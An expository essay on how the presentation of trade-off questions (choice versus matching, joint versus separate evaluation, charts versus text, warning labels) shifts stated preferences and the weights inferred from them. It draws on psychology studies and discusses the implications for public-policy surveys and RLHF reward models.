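# How the presentation of trade-off comparisons shapes the preferences people state

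## Trade-off questions and how their answers become preference weights

A trade-off comparison is a question about two options, each better than the other in at least one respect. Researchers use such questions to find out how much of one good a person would give up for a unit of another. This amount is the person's trade-off weight. The answer is a stated preference because the person reports it rather than showing it by buying something. Health researchers ask the public to weigh a treatment's safety against its cost, and environmental economists ask what people would pay for cleaner air or a protected wetland. AI developers collect comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a system on people's choices between its outputs.

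The answers depend partly on presentation. A format effect is a change in answers that comes from how a survey shows the options or collects the answer, while the options stay the same. Even a modest format effect can change the final weight a lot, and a small worked example shows why.

In this invented example, a public agency must choose between two tools for deciding who gets help. Tool 1 makes the right decision in 90% of cases but has a 10-point gap between two groups' outcomes. For example, if 80% of the eligible people in one group get help, only 70% of those in the other do. Tool 2 is right in 86% of cases and has a 2-point gap. A few hundred people take a survey that presents the pair as a forced choice, meaning they can answer only "tool 1" or "tool 2". Some surveys also allow "equal", which can mean several different things and requires extra terms in the mathematics.

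### From a split to a weight

A preference model is a formula that gives the probability of each answer from the assumed value of the options. Let each point of accuracy add $a$ to a tool's value and each point of gap take away $g$. Tool 1 has four more points of accuracy and eight more points of gap, so

$$V_1 - V_2 = 4a - 8g.$$

People don't always pick the more valuable option. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 observation that people who face the same pair of options repeatedly often choose one on some occasions and the other on the rest, with no sign that their tastes have changed. Modellers therefore add a random term to each option's value. In the usual notation, which Hess and Train (2017) follow, a person's utility from an option is a weighted sum of its attributes plus this random term,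 and the weights may differ from person to person.

The shape of the random part fixes the shape of the formula. If the random terms are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the answers follow what statisticians call a logit model, a result that the textbook chapter *Multiple Choice* sets out. For two options it reads

$$P(\text{tool 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_1-V_2)}}.$$

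When two tools have equal value, each is chosen in 50% of answers. A tool that is better by one unit is chosen in 73% of answers, and one that is better by two units in 88%. The Bradley-Terry model is the same formula written differently. Each option has a strength $w = e^{V}$, and the probability of choosing the first is $w_1/(w_1+w_2)$.

Economists developed models of this family to study many kinds of decision. Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* gives examples that include a customer choosing a product, a firm choosing a technology and a survey respondent choosing a number from one to five. RLHF uses the same family of models. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a "reward model" to them, typically a Bradley-Terry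 model, which predicts how much people would like a given response. Finally, they have the language model produce responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. Because the reward model is fitted to people's comparisons, it also picks up any effect that the format had on their answers.

If the answers about the two tools split 50/50, then $V_1 - V_2 = 0$, so $4a = 8g$, and one point of accuracy is worth two points of gap. This holds whatever the size of $a$.

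Now the agency's survey team changes only the layout of the question, and 60% of a fresh sample choose tool 1. The difference in value is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. This gives one equation with two unknowns, so the analyst has to fix one of them. If sensitivity to accuracy stays at $a = 0.2$ per point, then $0.8 - 8g = 0.405$, which gives $g \approx 0.049$, compared with 0.1 under the old layout. One point of accuracy is now worth about four points of gap instead of two. A ten-point shift in the answers has doubled this ratio, and a policymaker who reads only the ratio would conclude that the public cares half as much about the gap as it did before.

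How far the ratio moves depends heavily on the value at which $a$ is fixed. With $a = 0.4$, the 60/40 split makes an accuracy point worth about 2.7 points of gap. With $a = 0.1$, $g$ is slightly below zero, as if people did not mind the gap, and the ratio is meaningless. Real surveys solve part of this problem by asking about many pairs with different figures, which lets the analyst estimate $a$ and $g$ together. The estimates are still scaled relative to the amount of randomness in the answers, so only their ratio can be read directly as a trade-off. That ratio is unstable when the weight in the denominator is small. For example, economists commonly calculate willingness to pay by dividing an attribute's coefficient by the coefficient on cost. Carson (2019) points out that the correctly calculated standard error of this ratio is undefined, because the true cost coefficient might be arbitrarily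 close to zero.

A 50/50 split can also arise in several ways, which can't be told apart from a single split. Everyone might find the tools equally good. Half the sample might care only about accuracy and the other half only about the gap, in which case "one point is worth two" describes no one's preferences. Or people might be clicking at random.

### Two assumptions behind the inference

Inferring a weight from a split assumes that the weight existed before the question and that the question didn't change it. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995), a review of two decades of experiments, divides this assumption into two principles. Description invariance means that equivalent descriptions of the options produce the same preference. "Right in 90% of cases" and "wrong in 10% of cases" state the same fact about tool 1, so swapping one for the other should not change the preference.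 Procedure invariance means that equivalent ways of collecting the answer produce the same preference.

Weighing objects is the standard analogy for the second principle. Someone can compare two stones by putting them on opposite pans of a balance or by weighing each on a sliding scale. Both methods put the stones in the same order, which is why people can speak of a stone as having a single weight.

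Description invariance fails in an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Cailloux and Destercke summarise. Two groups chose between programmes to fight an epidemic that would otherwise kill 600 people. Both groups had the same options, but one group read about lives saved and the other about deaths, and their preferences differed in a predictable direction. Random inconsistency can't explain this difference, because it would not shift preferences in a predictable direction.

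### Choosing and matching

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) reported the classic failure of procedure invariance in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, which compared two ways of asking, choice and matching. In choice, a respondent sees both options in full and picks one. In matching, one figure is missing, and the respondent fills in the value that would make the options equally attractive.

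For the two tools, a matching question would leave out tool 1's accuracy and ask how accurate it must be, given its 10-point gap, to be exactly as good as tool 2. Someone who answers 92% is implying that tool 1's original 90% is not enough, so the researcher infers that this person would choose tool 2 from the original pair. The method is attractive because each answer gives a trade-off directly (here, six points of accuracy for eight points of gap), whereas a choice shows only which tool the person prefers.

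One of their problems offered two programmes for a polluted beach, a complete clean-up for $750,000 a year and a partial one for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose between them, 48% took the complete clean-up. Of 170 who did the matching task, only 12% gave figures that implied they would take it. The difference was wider in a problem about road safety, where 67% chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life, but 4% of the matching answers favoured it. Under the logit formula, the beach result is a shift of about 1.9 units of value and the road result a shift of about 3.9, compared with 0.4 for the invented change of layout above.

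Tversky and colleagues used the term "prominence effect" for this pattern, in which the more important attribute weighs more heavily in choice than in matching. They proposed that people think differently in the two tasks. A person who has to choose can look for a reason that is easy to find and defend to others, such as "it saves more lives." A person who has to fill in a number must work out how many dollars the extra lives are worth. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993) reports results that fit this account. Judgments of how strongly people preferred an option behaved like choices, money valuations behaved like matching, and ratings on a scale fell in between.

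The effect also appears when the same people do both tasks. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, ran a preregistered study with 1,217 members of the Swedish public and 131 international experts on health priorities. Participants read about roughly 1,000 cancer patients and two treatments that differed only in risk and cost. The riskier treatment cost one million kronor per patient, and 1% of patients died during it. Nobody died during the safer one. Participants filled in the cost that would make the safer treatment equally attractive, and later in the survey they had to choose between the two treatments at those costs. Although they had set the cost themselves to make the treatments equally attractive, 90% of the public and 81% of the experts chose the safer one. In a second scenario, where the risk was a 2% chance of paralysis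 instead of death, the shares were 94% and 86%.

These percentages are weaker evidence against matching than they appear. The cancer figure for the public rests on 660 people, because the researchers had decided in advance to exclude anyone who priced the safer treatment no higher than the riskier one, which removed nearly half the sample. So many unusable answers suggest that a lot of people find matching hard or don't accept its terms. Also, someone who finds two options equally good loses nothing by choosing the safer one every time. A lopsided result therefore refutes the hypothesis that Persson and colleagues tested, that people choose at random between options they value equally, but it doesn't prove that the stated price was wrong. This second objection doesn't apply to the beach and road experiments, because the fixed prices there were not each person's own point of indifference,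 and the two methods produced opposite majorities, or nearly did.

Economists had disputed a related finding for years. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest win and the other with a low chance of a large one. In one typical pair, the two bets were about equally popular, yet 87% of the people who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the other. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts and designed experiments to address them. These reversals between choice and price persisted even when they added incentives and let people declare themselves indifferent. A later experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that only 10% of the reversals involved choices that contradicted each other, while the other 90%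 involved a conflict between people's choices and their prices.

The strongest counterevidence comes from experimental markets. Slovic reports that two teams eventually eliminated the reversals there, but they needed repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People can evidently learn to make their choices consistent with the prices they state when inconsistency costs them money. But a survey respondent usually answers once, gets no feedback and loses no money by giving inconsistent answers.

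### Preferences that people build while answering

When two sound methods disagree, Slovic thinks the question of which one is biased may have no answer. In his view, people often have no "master list" of preferences to consult, so they construct an answer on the spot, perhaps by starting from a number on the page and adjusting it, or by going with the most important attribute. Lichtenstein and Slovic add, in their edited book *The Construction of Preference*, that people will use whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

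Slovic limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgical treatments or environmental policies. People don't need to construct a preference for higher pay over lower pay, but researchers tend to ask about unfamiliar trade-offs. In one experiment Slovic describes, people compared better air quality with a better computer. They tended to choose the air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them did both. He suggests that choosing makes people think of noble reasons, while pricing makes them think of what computers cost. Some of his colleagues concluded that survey designers should help people build a defensible value instead of trying to uncover an existing one. It is harder to tell whether a value built that way is evidence of what people care about than to tell whether the format changed it.

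For the two tools, the possible cues include whether a respondent sees both tools side by side or only one, whether the accuracy and the gap appear as bars on a chart or in a sentence, whether they are given as exact figures or as a phrase such as "slightly less accurate", and whether the answer sheet includes an equal option. Replacing a chart with a sentence that gives the same figures is a clean test of description invariance. Replacing the figures with a phrase is less clean, because a respondent who reads "slightly" has less information than one who reads "four points" and could reasonably give a different answer.

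## Seeing the options together or one at a time

A respondent who sees only tool 1 has nothing to compare its 10-point gap with. Few people know what such tools usually achieve, so most can't tell whether 10 points is a lot. When respondents also see tool 2, with its 2-point gap, the 10 points look bad. Psychologists call it joint evaluation when people judge options side by side, and separate evaluation when they judge each option alone.

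People can rank the same options in opposite orders depending on whether they see them together or one at a time. The Conversable Economist blog post *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who counts these reversals among the most intriguing findings of the last quarter-century of behavioural science. They differ from the conflict between choice and matching because the question, such as "How much would you pay for this?", can stay the same whether the options appear together or separately.

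### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine they were music majors planning to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. One group saw both and named a price for each. Two other groups saw one dictionary each and believed it was the only one in the shop.

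People who saw both dictionaries offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, a difference too large to plausibly be chance (t = 7.11). Among people who saw only one, offers were higher for the dictionary with 10,000 entries, but the evidence for this difference was weak (t = 1.69, p = 0.1). A gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten even if both dictionaries appealed equally. The shift in preference between seeing both and seeing only one was very clear (t = 4.56).

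Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are harder than others to judge without a comparison. Few students know how many entries a music dictionary usually has, so 10,000 and 20,000 make much the same impression on someone who sees only one of the figures. But everyone knows that a torn cover is worse than an intact one, so people who judge a single dictionary rely mostly on the cover. People who see both dictionaries notice that one has twice as many entries, and they give the number of entries more weight. Seeing both does little to help them judge the cover, because they could already judge it on its own.

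A few symbols make the conditions exact. Let $h$ be what the extra entries are worth to someone who sees both dictionaries, and $e$ what the intact cover is worth. Let $k$, between 0 and 1, be the share of $h$ that remains when people see only one. The longer dictionary wins side by side if $h > e$, and loses in separate evaluation if $kh < e$, so a reversal requires

$$kh < e < h.$$

Switching from joint to separate evaluation can shift preference only towards the option that is better on the easy attribute. Even when the preference doesn't reverse, a researcher who estimates a trade-off weight from separate ratings will get $k$ times the weight that side-by-side answers would give.

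If this account is right, telling people what the hard-to-judge figure means should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this on 202 students with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, while the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All the students read that lower distortion means better sound, and some also read that most players fall between 0.002% and 0.012%. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the average prices people offered.

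| | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together, no range given | $228 | $204 |
| Seen alone, no range given | $212 | $256 |
| Seen together, range given | $222 | $186 |
| Seen alone, range given | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, people would pay $24 more for the better-sounding player when they saw both players together, but $44 less when they saw only one. With the range, they would pay more for it in both cases. The prominence effect can't explain this, because the range gave no information about how much sound quality matters. It only helped people see whether 0.01% was good or bad.

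There is stronger evidence that preferences shift between seeing options together and seeing them one at a time than that they fully reverse. In all four of Hsee's 1996 experiments, the preference in one of the two modes was not significant at the 5% level. In one experiment, students set a salary for a computer programmer. Those who saw only one candidate offered $32,700 to the one with high grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience. Those who saw both offered $31,200 to the candidate with high grades and $33,200 to the one with more experience, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.1). The shift between modes was significant at the 1% level or better in every experiment where Hsee predicted one. The shift matters more for a survey, because a trade-off weight can halve without changing which option most people prefer.

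Information about the range of possible scores, or just the average, can provide a reference point without a second option. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a foreign university applicant from 0 to 10, given her score in an exam they had never heard of. The score varied between groups, from 1,100 to 1,400. Among students who knew nothing else about the exam, the average rating rose from 5.1 at the lowest score to 5.8 at the highest. Among those who knew that the average score was 1,250, the rating rose from 4.6 to 6.8, with most of the rise between 1,200 and 1,300. Among those who knew that the worst score was 1,100 and the best 1,400, it rose from 3.0 to 8.3, more than seven times the increase among students with no background information.

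The agency could do something similar for its two tools by telling people how accurate such tools usually are and how large the gap usually is. But whoever writes that information also influences people's answers. Hsee and colleagues expect a 20-point difference in an admissions test to look bigger if people believe that scores run from 550 to 650 rather than from 400 to 800. Joint evaluation has the same kind of influence, because the second option gives people a reference point that the researcher picked. Tool 1's 10-point gap looks bad next to a 2-point gap but would look good next to a 25-point gap.

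### Differences that people don't notice later

People usually compare things before they choose and then live with only one of them. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that comparison makes people overestimate how much some differences will matter to them afterwards. They asked 249 students to imagine having written a book of poems and selling it on campus. One group considered four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each, on a scale from 1 to 9. Four other groups considered one figure each.

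| Copies sold | Average happiness, all four figures seen | Average happiness, one figure seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

People who saw only one figure were about equally happy with 80, 160 or 240 sales, and unhappy with zero. Hsee and Zhang argue that people who see a single value mostly sort it into good or bad, while people who see several side by side view every step up the scale as an improvement. They therefore expect people comparing options to exaggerate differences of degree, such as $60,000 against $70,000 in salary, but to be fairly accurate about differences of kind, such as a dull job against an interesting one. They also expect the effect to vanish where people know the scale well, and it did when they replaced the sales figures with grades from A to D.

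A second experiment, with 243 students in China, had real consequences. The options were to write about a failure in one's life while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of the students who chose for somebody else, 65% picked the failure and the big chocolate. Students who did one task without knowing about the other rated the whole experience on a scale from −4 to +4, averaging −0.71 for the failure with the big chocolate and 2.41 for the success with the small one. The size of the chocolate made no detectable difference to how much they enjoyed it. Another 33 students predicted which option would make others happier, and 66% named the failure, so the choosers probably believed their choice would make the other person happier.

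Distinction bias has only partial independent support. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. The *Distinction Bias* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the overall outcome as "mixed", although the book-sales result held up.

Distinction bias also rests on the assumption that a choice should be judged by how people feel afterwards. That is a sensible test for a flat or a pair of loudspeakers, but a poor one for the agency's tools. Nobody living under tool 1 can feel a 10-point gap, because each person sees only their own decision, yet a larger gap still means that more people in one group go without help they should have had. A respondent who sees one tool and barely reacts to whether the gap is 2 points or 10 is therefore missing something that matters. Hsee and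 Zhang extend their argument to policymakers, who compare policies while the public lives with one. The extension works for policies that mainly affect daily experience, such as noise limits, but much less well for policies about who gets treatment or who is wrongly refused.

RLHF has the same mismatch between the person who judges and the person who uses the result. Raters compare two responses to a request, while a user normally reads one. If distinction bias applies, raters will give too much weight to differences of degree, such as a slightly more detailed answer. Rating one response at a time would reduce that problem but bring back the one seen with the dictionaries. A rater who doesn't know what a complete answer would contain may go by what is easy to judge, such as tidy formatting. Both predictions extrapolate from experiments on consumer goods and moods, and experienced raters may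 know the scale well enough for the two methods to give the same results.

### Moral judgments, jointly and separately

The earliest demonstrated reversal between the two modes involved fairness. As Hsee and colleagues recount, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Sally White described a dispute between neighbours and asked people to judge possible settlements. One gave the respondent $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people compared the two, 75% found the first more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. People can easily recognise unequal treatment in a single offer, but they need a comparison to see that the equal settlement gives them $100 less.

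An experiment with the trolley problem complicates the possible conclusion that joint evaluation makes people care more about outcomes and less about principles. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay, Cushman, and Bazerman (2017) divided 300 online participants into three groups. The first group read that a runaway boxcar would kill three workmen unless they flipped a switch to divert it to a side track, where it would kill one man, and 75.5% said they would flip it. The second group read about five workmen and a switch that would drop a large man through a trap door in front of the boxcar, killing him but slowing it enough for the five to escape. Only 41% said they would flip this switch, although it would save more people.

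The third group faced both emergencies at once and had time to use only one switch. In this group, 45% dropped the man, 18.1% diverted the boxcar and 37.2% did nothing.

Part of the fall in support for diverting, from 75.5% to 18.1%, doesn't reflect a change in moral views. The third group had an extra option, and diverting now meant leaving five other people to die. Suppose everyone kept the views they would have had if they had seen each option alone, and anyone willing to drop the man was also willing to divert the boxcar. Then 41% would drop the man, since that saves more people, 34.5% would divert and 24.5% would do nothing. Actual support for diverting was about 16 points below this baseline, and most of the difference went to doing nothing.

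Barak-Corren and Bazerman think comparison makes people look for a principle they can state. Two easy ones are "save the most lives", which favours dropping the man, and "never harm anyone", which favours doing nothing. Diverting is the best choice only for someone who thinks it is worse to use a person's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Few people can put that distinction into words, even though their answers follow it when they see the options one at a time. Tversky and colleagues explained the prominence effect in a similar way.

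If so, side-by-side moral questions will tend to understate any distinction that people act on but can't explain. Some philosophers think this particular distinction is sound, in which case the side-by-side answers leave out a real moral difference. Others think it is a confusion that people are right to drop once they see the two cases together. The experiment can't show which view is correct.

### Is joint evaluation the better guide?

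The best argument for joint evaluation is that it gives people more information. Without it, they sometimes make plain mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that when people saw only one of two dinnerware sets, they judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. Anyone who got the larger set could throw the broken pieces away and still have more. People who saw both sets judged the larger one more favourably.

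The CD player experiment provides subtler support. Once people knew the usual range of distortion, the ratings from those who saw only one player put the two in the same order as the ratings from those who saw both. This is good evidence that the separate ratings had originally produced a different order because people lacked that information, not because they had different values.

The argument weakens when a comparison does more than inform. The students who chose the larger chocolate had more information than those who saw only one option, yet their choice was worse for other people's happiness. More information would not settle the neighbour dispute either, because two people who know exactly what equality costs can still disagree about whether it is worth $100. Neither mode is reliably better, so the choice depends on what the answers are for. An agency that must pick one of two tools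 has to weigh accuracy against the gap, and respondents can help with that only if they see what they would give up by choosing each tool. If the agency wants to know whether people would accept tool 1 as a service, asking about that tool alone is closer to the situation they will be in.

Showing the options on successive pages is a compromise between joint and separate evaluation. Hsee and colleagues point out that someone who judges a second option may remember the first and compare them. Barak-Corren and Bazerman cite several studies that presented trolley cases in sequence, in which people found diverting the trolley less acceptable after reading a version where they had to push a man to his death. A researcher who wants fully separate judgments needs different people for each option.

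### Rows, columns and sides

A joint display can group its figures by attribute or by option. A table with one row for accuracy and one for the gap puts 90% beside 86%, whereas a separate paragraph about each tool puts 90% beside that tool's own 10-point gap. The evaluability hypothesis implies that the table will help more with attributes that are hard to evaluate, because it lets readers compare the tools on each attribute with almost no effort.

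Seeing options together or one at a time could affect preferences even when people understand every figure. Hsee describes a second explanation for reversals. People who judge one option add up its good and bad points, while people who see two find the difference on each attribute and then add up the differences. These two methods can lead to different preferences if each extra unit of an attribute counts for less than the one before.

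Suppose, for an invented example, that value grows with the square root of a benefit and falls in the same way with a harm. Plan A brings a district 100 jobs and worsens an air-quality index by 9 points. Plan B brings 64 jobs and improves the index by 9 points. Someone who totals each plan separately gets

$$A = \sqrt{100} - \sqrt{9} = 7, \qquad B = \sqrt{64} + \sqrt{9} = 11,$$

and prefers B. Someone who compares the plans attribute by attribute finds that A is ahead by 36 jobs, worth $\sqrt{36} = 6$, and B is ahead by 18 index points, worth $\sqrt{18} \approx 4.2$. This person prefers A. A table with a row for each attribute invites the second method, and a paragraph for each plan invites the first. Whether real respondents switch methods when the layout changes is something a researcher can check by giving each layout to a random half of the sample.

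A simpler problem is that the trolley experiment can't separate a preference for saving five people from any tendency to pick whatever is on the left. The third group read that the man above the trap door was on the left and the side track was on the right.

Even a modest habit of this kind can badly distort a trade-off weight. Suppose that 80% of the agency's respondents read the question properly and 60% of these prefer tool 1, while the other 20% always click on the left. If tool 1 is always on the left, it gets 68% of the answers. Under the logit formula, with sensitivity to accuracy again fixed at 0.2 per point, one point of accuracy then appears to be worth about 35 points of gap, whereas the careful respondents' answers imply about four. If the survey puts tool 1 on a random side for each person, tool 1 gets 58% and the estimate is about 3.4. Random placement removes tool 1's advantage,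 although the careless answers still move the result towards 50/50. The researcher can also measure the habit, because tool 1 gets 68% when it is on the left and 48% when it is on the right, and the 20-point difference equals the share of people who always click on the left.

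## Charts against words

A sentence that gives tool 1's accuracy as 90% and tool 2's as 86% contains the same information as two labelled bars. Readers of the sentence have to subtract to find the difference, while readers of the chart see it as a difference in bar length, which looks larger or smaller depending on the scale of the axis.

The two accuracy bars are almost equally long if their axis starts at 0, but if it starts at 85, tool 1's bar is five times as long as tool 2's, because it rises 5 points above the baseline instead of 1. The two bars for the gap, at 10 points and 2 points, also differ by a factor of five when their axis starts at 0. Moving the accuracy baseline therefore makes a small lead in accuracy look as large as the difference in fairness. *Adapt/Exchange Decisions Depend on Structural and Surface Features* (Müller, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which people gave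 an attribute more weight when researchers stretched its axis, or when they showed it as a graph instead of numbers.

Charts also direct attention, because people notice a tall bar before they read its label. The designer therefore influences the answer by choosing which quantities to show as bars. One chart might show the gap between groups, so that tool 1's weakness is a tall bar. Another might show the share of each group that gets help, with tool 1's bars at 80% and 70%. The gap is then a small difference in height between two tall bars, and readers have to look for it.

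### Investing with fair and biased models

*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues, 2023) used the second kind of chart in an investment game. Participants repeatedly chose which of two machine learning models should invest their money, after seeing how much each had returned to men and to women. One model gave both genders the same return, while the other favoured one gender but had a higher average. In one pair, the fair model returned 50% to everyone, and the biased model returned 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. Participants saw only the returns for each gender, so they had to work out the average and the bias themselves.

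The researchers recruited adults in the United States online and kept 1,326 after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave nonsense answers. Each person played 48 rounds. Half read the returns as text and half saw bar charts. Half invested for themselves and half for a client whose gender they didn't know. Nobody gained or lost real money through their choices.

Gaba and colleagues predicted that more people would choose the fair model with text than with bar charts. Printed numbers make it easy to calculate the bias by subtracting one gender's return from the other's. On a bar chart, the biggest return stands out most, so they expected bars to draw people towards profit. As predicted, participants chose the fair model in 49.8% of cases with text and 34.8% with bars. When the biased model disadvantaged their own gender, the figures were 63.3% and 45.8%.

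Chance is unlikely to explain a difference of 15 points. Even if each person gave the same answer in all 48 rounds, so that the experiment effectively collected one answer per person, the standard error of the difference would be only about 3 points.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Participants could explain their choice in 16 of the rounds, and the researchers sorted the explanations into seven categories. Some people compared the size of the bias, while others picked whichever model paid their own gender more. This "self-profit" strategy was more common with bars, perhaps because people looked first at the bar for their own gender. But people's explanations of their own choices are not always reliable, and one of the seven categories was for explanations that contradicted the choice.

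If people look for their own bar in a chart, the effect should depend on whose money is at stake. When the biased model favoured their own gender, participants chose the fair model in 21.7% of cases when investing for themselves and 38.3% when investing for a client. Respondents who will never use the agency's service more closely resemble the participants investing for a client, so a chart might distract them less.

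### A second experiment with the opposite result

Gaba and colleagues then tested whether their result depended on the particular wording or chart style. Of 410 new participants, half read eight wordings and half saw four bar designs that varied in colour and arrangement. The fair model always returned 50%. The biased model returned either 55% to one gender and 65% to the other, or 35% and 85%, so its average was 60% in both cases.

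This time people chose the fair model slightly more often with bars (42.71%) than with text (40.95%). Answers were similar across the different wordings and across the bar designs. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the advantage of text as a general finding.

The researchers deny that the two results conflict. They consider a direct comparison invalid because the first experiment covered many levels of bias and the second only two. They are right that a format can matter a lot at some levels and not at others, but this narrows the first finding. If text has no advantage when the bias is 10 or 50 points, its average advantage in the first experiment must come from other levels or from some other difference between the experiments. The researchers took both levels from the first experiment, so they could check this by comparing text and bars at those levels in the earlier data.

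They also report that the small advantage for bars is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test is unsound. They used bootstrapping, which means drawing repeated random samples from the same participants to see how much a result varies. They then treated the percentage from each resample as a new observation. Drawing more resamples could therefore make even a tiny difference look significant. With 100 resamples, four pairs, twelve displays and two genders, this gives 9,600 observations from about 400 people, which matches the degrees of freedom they report.

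If we instead treat each person as giving only one independent answer, the standard error is about 5 points, and the 1.8-point lead for bars is indistinguishable from zero. The data still rule out a 15-point lead for text at these two levels.

The logit formula puts these effects on a common scale. Switching from bars to text moved the answers by about 0.62 units of value towards the fair model in the first experiment, and by 0.07 units away from it in the second. In the second experiment, increasing the bias from 10 to 50 points raised choices of the fair model from 25.70% to 57.95%, a shift of about 1.38 units. At that rate, switching to text had the same effect as adding 18 points to the bias in the first experiment and removing 2 points in the second. Because the effect differed between the experiments, the agency can't use a number from this study to correct for its choice of format.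 It would have to test both formats with its own figures.

### The effect of a warning

In a third experiment, 209 people saw bar charts for the same pairs, some with the warning "This robot is unfair to a specific gender". Without a warning, they chose the fair model in 38.0% of cases. That share rose to 54.2% when the warning appeared above the biased model and fell to 25.4% when it appeared above the fair model, even though the bars showed that the fair model treated men and women equally.

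Gaba and colleagues add that a correct warning led people to make fair choices more often than text did in the first experiment. By their own reasoning, that comparison is invalid because the two experiments used different levels of bias. The comparison between the correct warning and unlabelled charts is sound because the same people saw all three versions in random order.

Even a correct warning changes more than the format. It adds the claim that the difference is unfair, which the bars alone do not make, and it may also suggest which answer the researcher wants. Some people who avoided the wrongly labelled model may not have checked the bars, while others may have assumed the warning referred to something missing from the chart. For the agency, calling the 10-point gap "unfairness" instead of "difference between groups" could matter more than whether the gap appears in a chart or a sentence.

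### Other ways to display a model's mistakes

Other kinds of chart may have different effects from bars. Gaba and colleagues cite an experiment by van Berkel and colleagues (2021), which found that scatterplots can make an algorithm seem less fair than text does. If scatterplots make unfairness easier to see, they might make people more likely to choose a fairer model, whereas bars in the investment game seemed to make them less likely to. But van Berkel and colleagues measured how fair people thought an algorithm was, and someone can recognise that a model is unfair and still choose it for its higher return.

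*Keeping Designers in the Loop* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) let people choose from a range of models instead of a pair. The models predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Disparity was measured as the difference between Black and white defendants in the number of false positives or false negatives, whichever difference was larger. The model at one end of the range made 1,253 mistakes with a disparity of 158, while the model at the other end made 1,651 mistakes with a disparity of 21. On average, reducing the disparity by one added about three mistakes.

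The study randomly assigned people to three groups and analysed answers from 286 of them. One group saw each defendant as a dot in one of four boxes, which separated correct predictions from the two kinds of mistake. Another read the same counts as text, and the third saw neither. On questions about the trade-offs, the third group got 36.7% right, the dot group 55.8% and the text group 65.6%. The difference between dots and text was not statistically significant, but groups of about 90 people are too small for that result to show that the two work equally well.

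When participants picked the model that best matched their values, 21.8% chose the one with the least disparity and 16.8% the one with the fewest mistakes. Yu and colleagues report these choices for both displays together, so they provide no evidence about whether people chose differently with dots than with text. Offering a range of models did have an advantage, because a near-even split between only two could have hidden how many people wanted an extreme.

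### When the average stays the same but the weight changes

The investment game compared different people, whereas in Müller's experiments the same people made choices with both graphs and numbers. They played chemical plant operators who had to improve a product, either by changing the current reactor's settings ("Adapt") or by replacing the reactor with a bigger one ("Exchange"). Each question was a trade-off between risk and effort. Adapting always required larger changes to temperature and mixing speed, which put the product at risk. Exchanging required smaller changes, but participants then had to restack five toy blocks, which stood in for the physical work of replacing a reactor.

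The 25 participants saw the required changes in three formats, in random order. One was a pair of graphs where they could count the grid steps from the current settings to the new ones. Another gave a separate number of steps for each setting, and the third gave one total for each option. They chose Exchange in 31.4% of cases with graphs, 45.6% with separate numbers and 47.3% with totals.

However, the numbers went up to 18, while the axes of the graphs ran from 0 to 1, so adapting may have looked more costly in numbers. Müller repeated the experiment with 25 other people and divided all the numbers by 20 to match the axes. The shares were now 37.5%, 41.8% and 43.9%, and the differences were no longer significant. The formats could still differ somewhat, since the sample was small, but the result suggests that part of the original effect came from the size of the numbers.

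The formats still differed in how strongly people responded to the amount of change each option required. Exchange needed half as much change to the settings as Adapt in some trials, and only a sixth as much in others. As expected, Exchange was more popular when it needed only a sixth, but the size of the increase differed between formats.

| Rise in choices of Exchange | Graphs | Separate numbers | Totals |
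|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 9.9 points | 17.9 points | 27.6 points |
| Second experiment (same scale) | 9.5 points | 17.9 points | 22.3 points |

In the second experiment, people responded to the costs only about half as strongly with graphs as with numbers, so a trade-off weight estimated from the graphs could be much too low. A researcher who looked only at the overall percentages might miss this difference and conclude that format hardly mattered. A survey needs several pairs with different figures in each format to detect it.

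Müller suggests three possible reasons. The graphs may have overloaded people, since they also showed production thresholds and the limits of each reactor. They may have made it more obvious that both options were within safe limits, so a difference in cost mattered less. Or they may have reminded people of a real plant, where replacing a reactor brings risks that the figures leave out. The weaker response would be a mistake only if overload caused it. Because the graphs contained extra information, comparing them with numbers doesn't isolate the effect of format.

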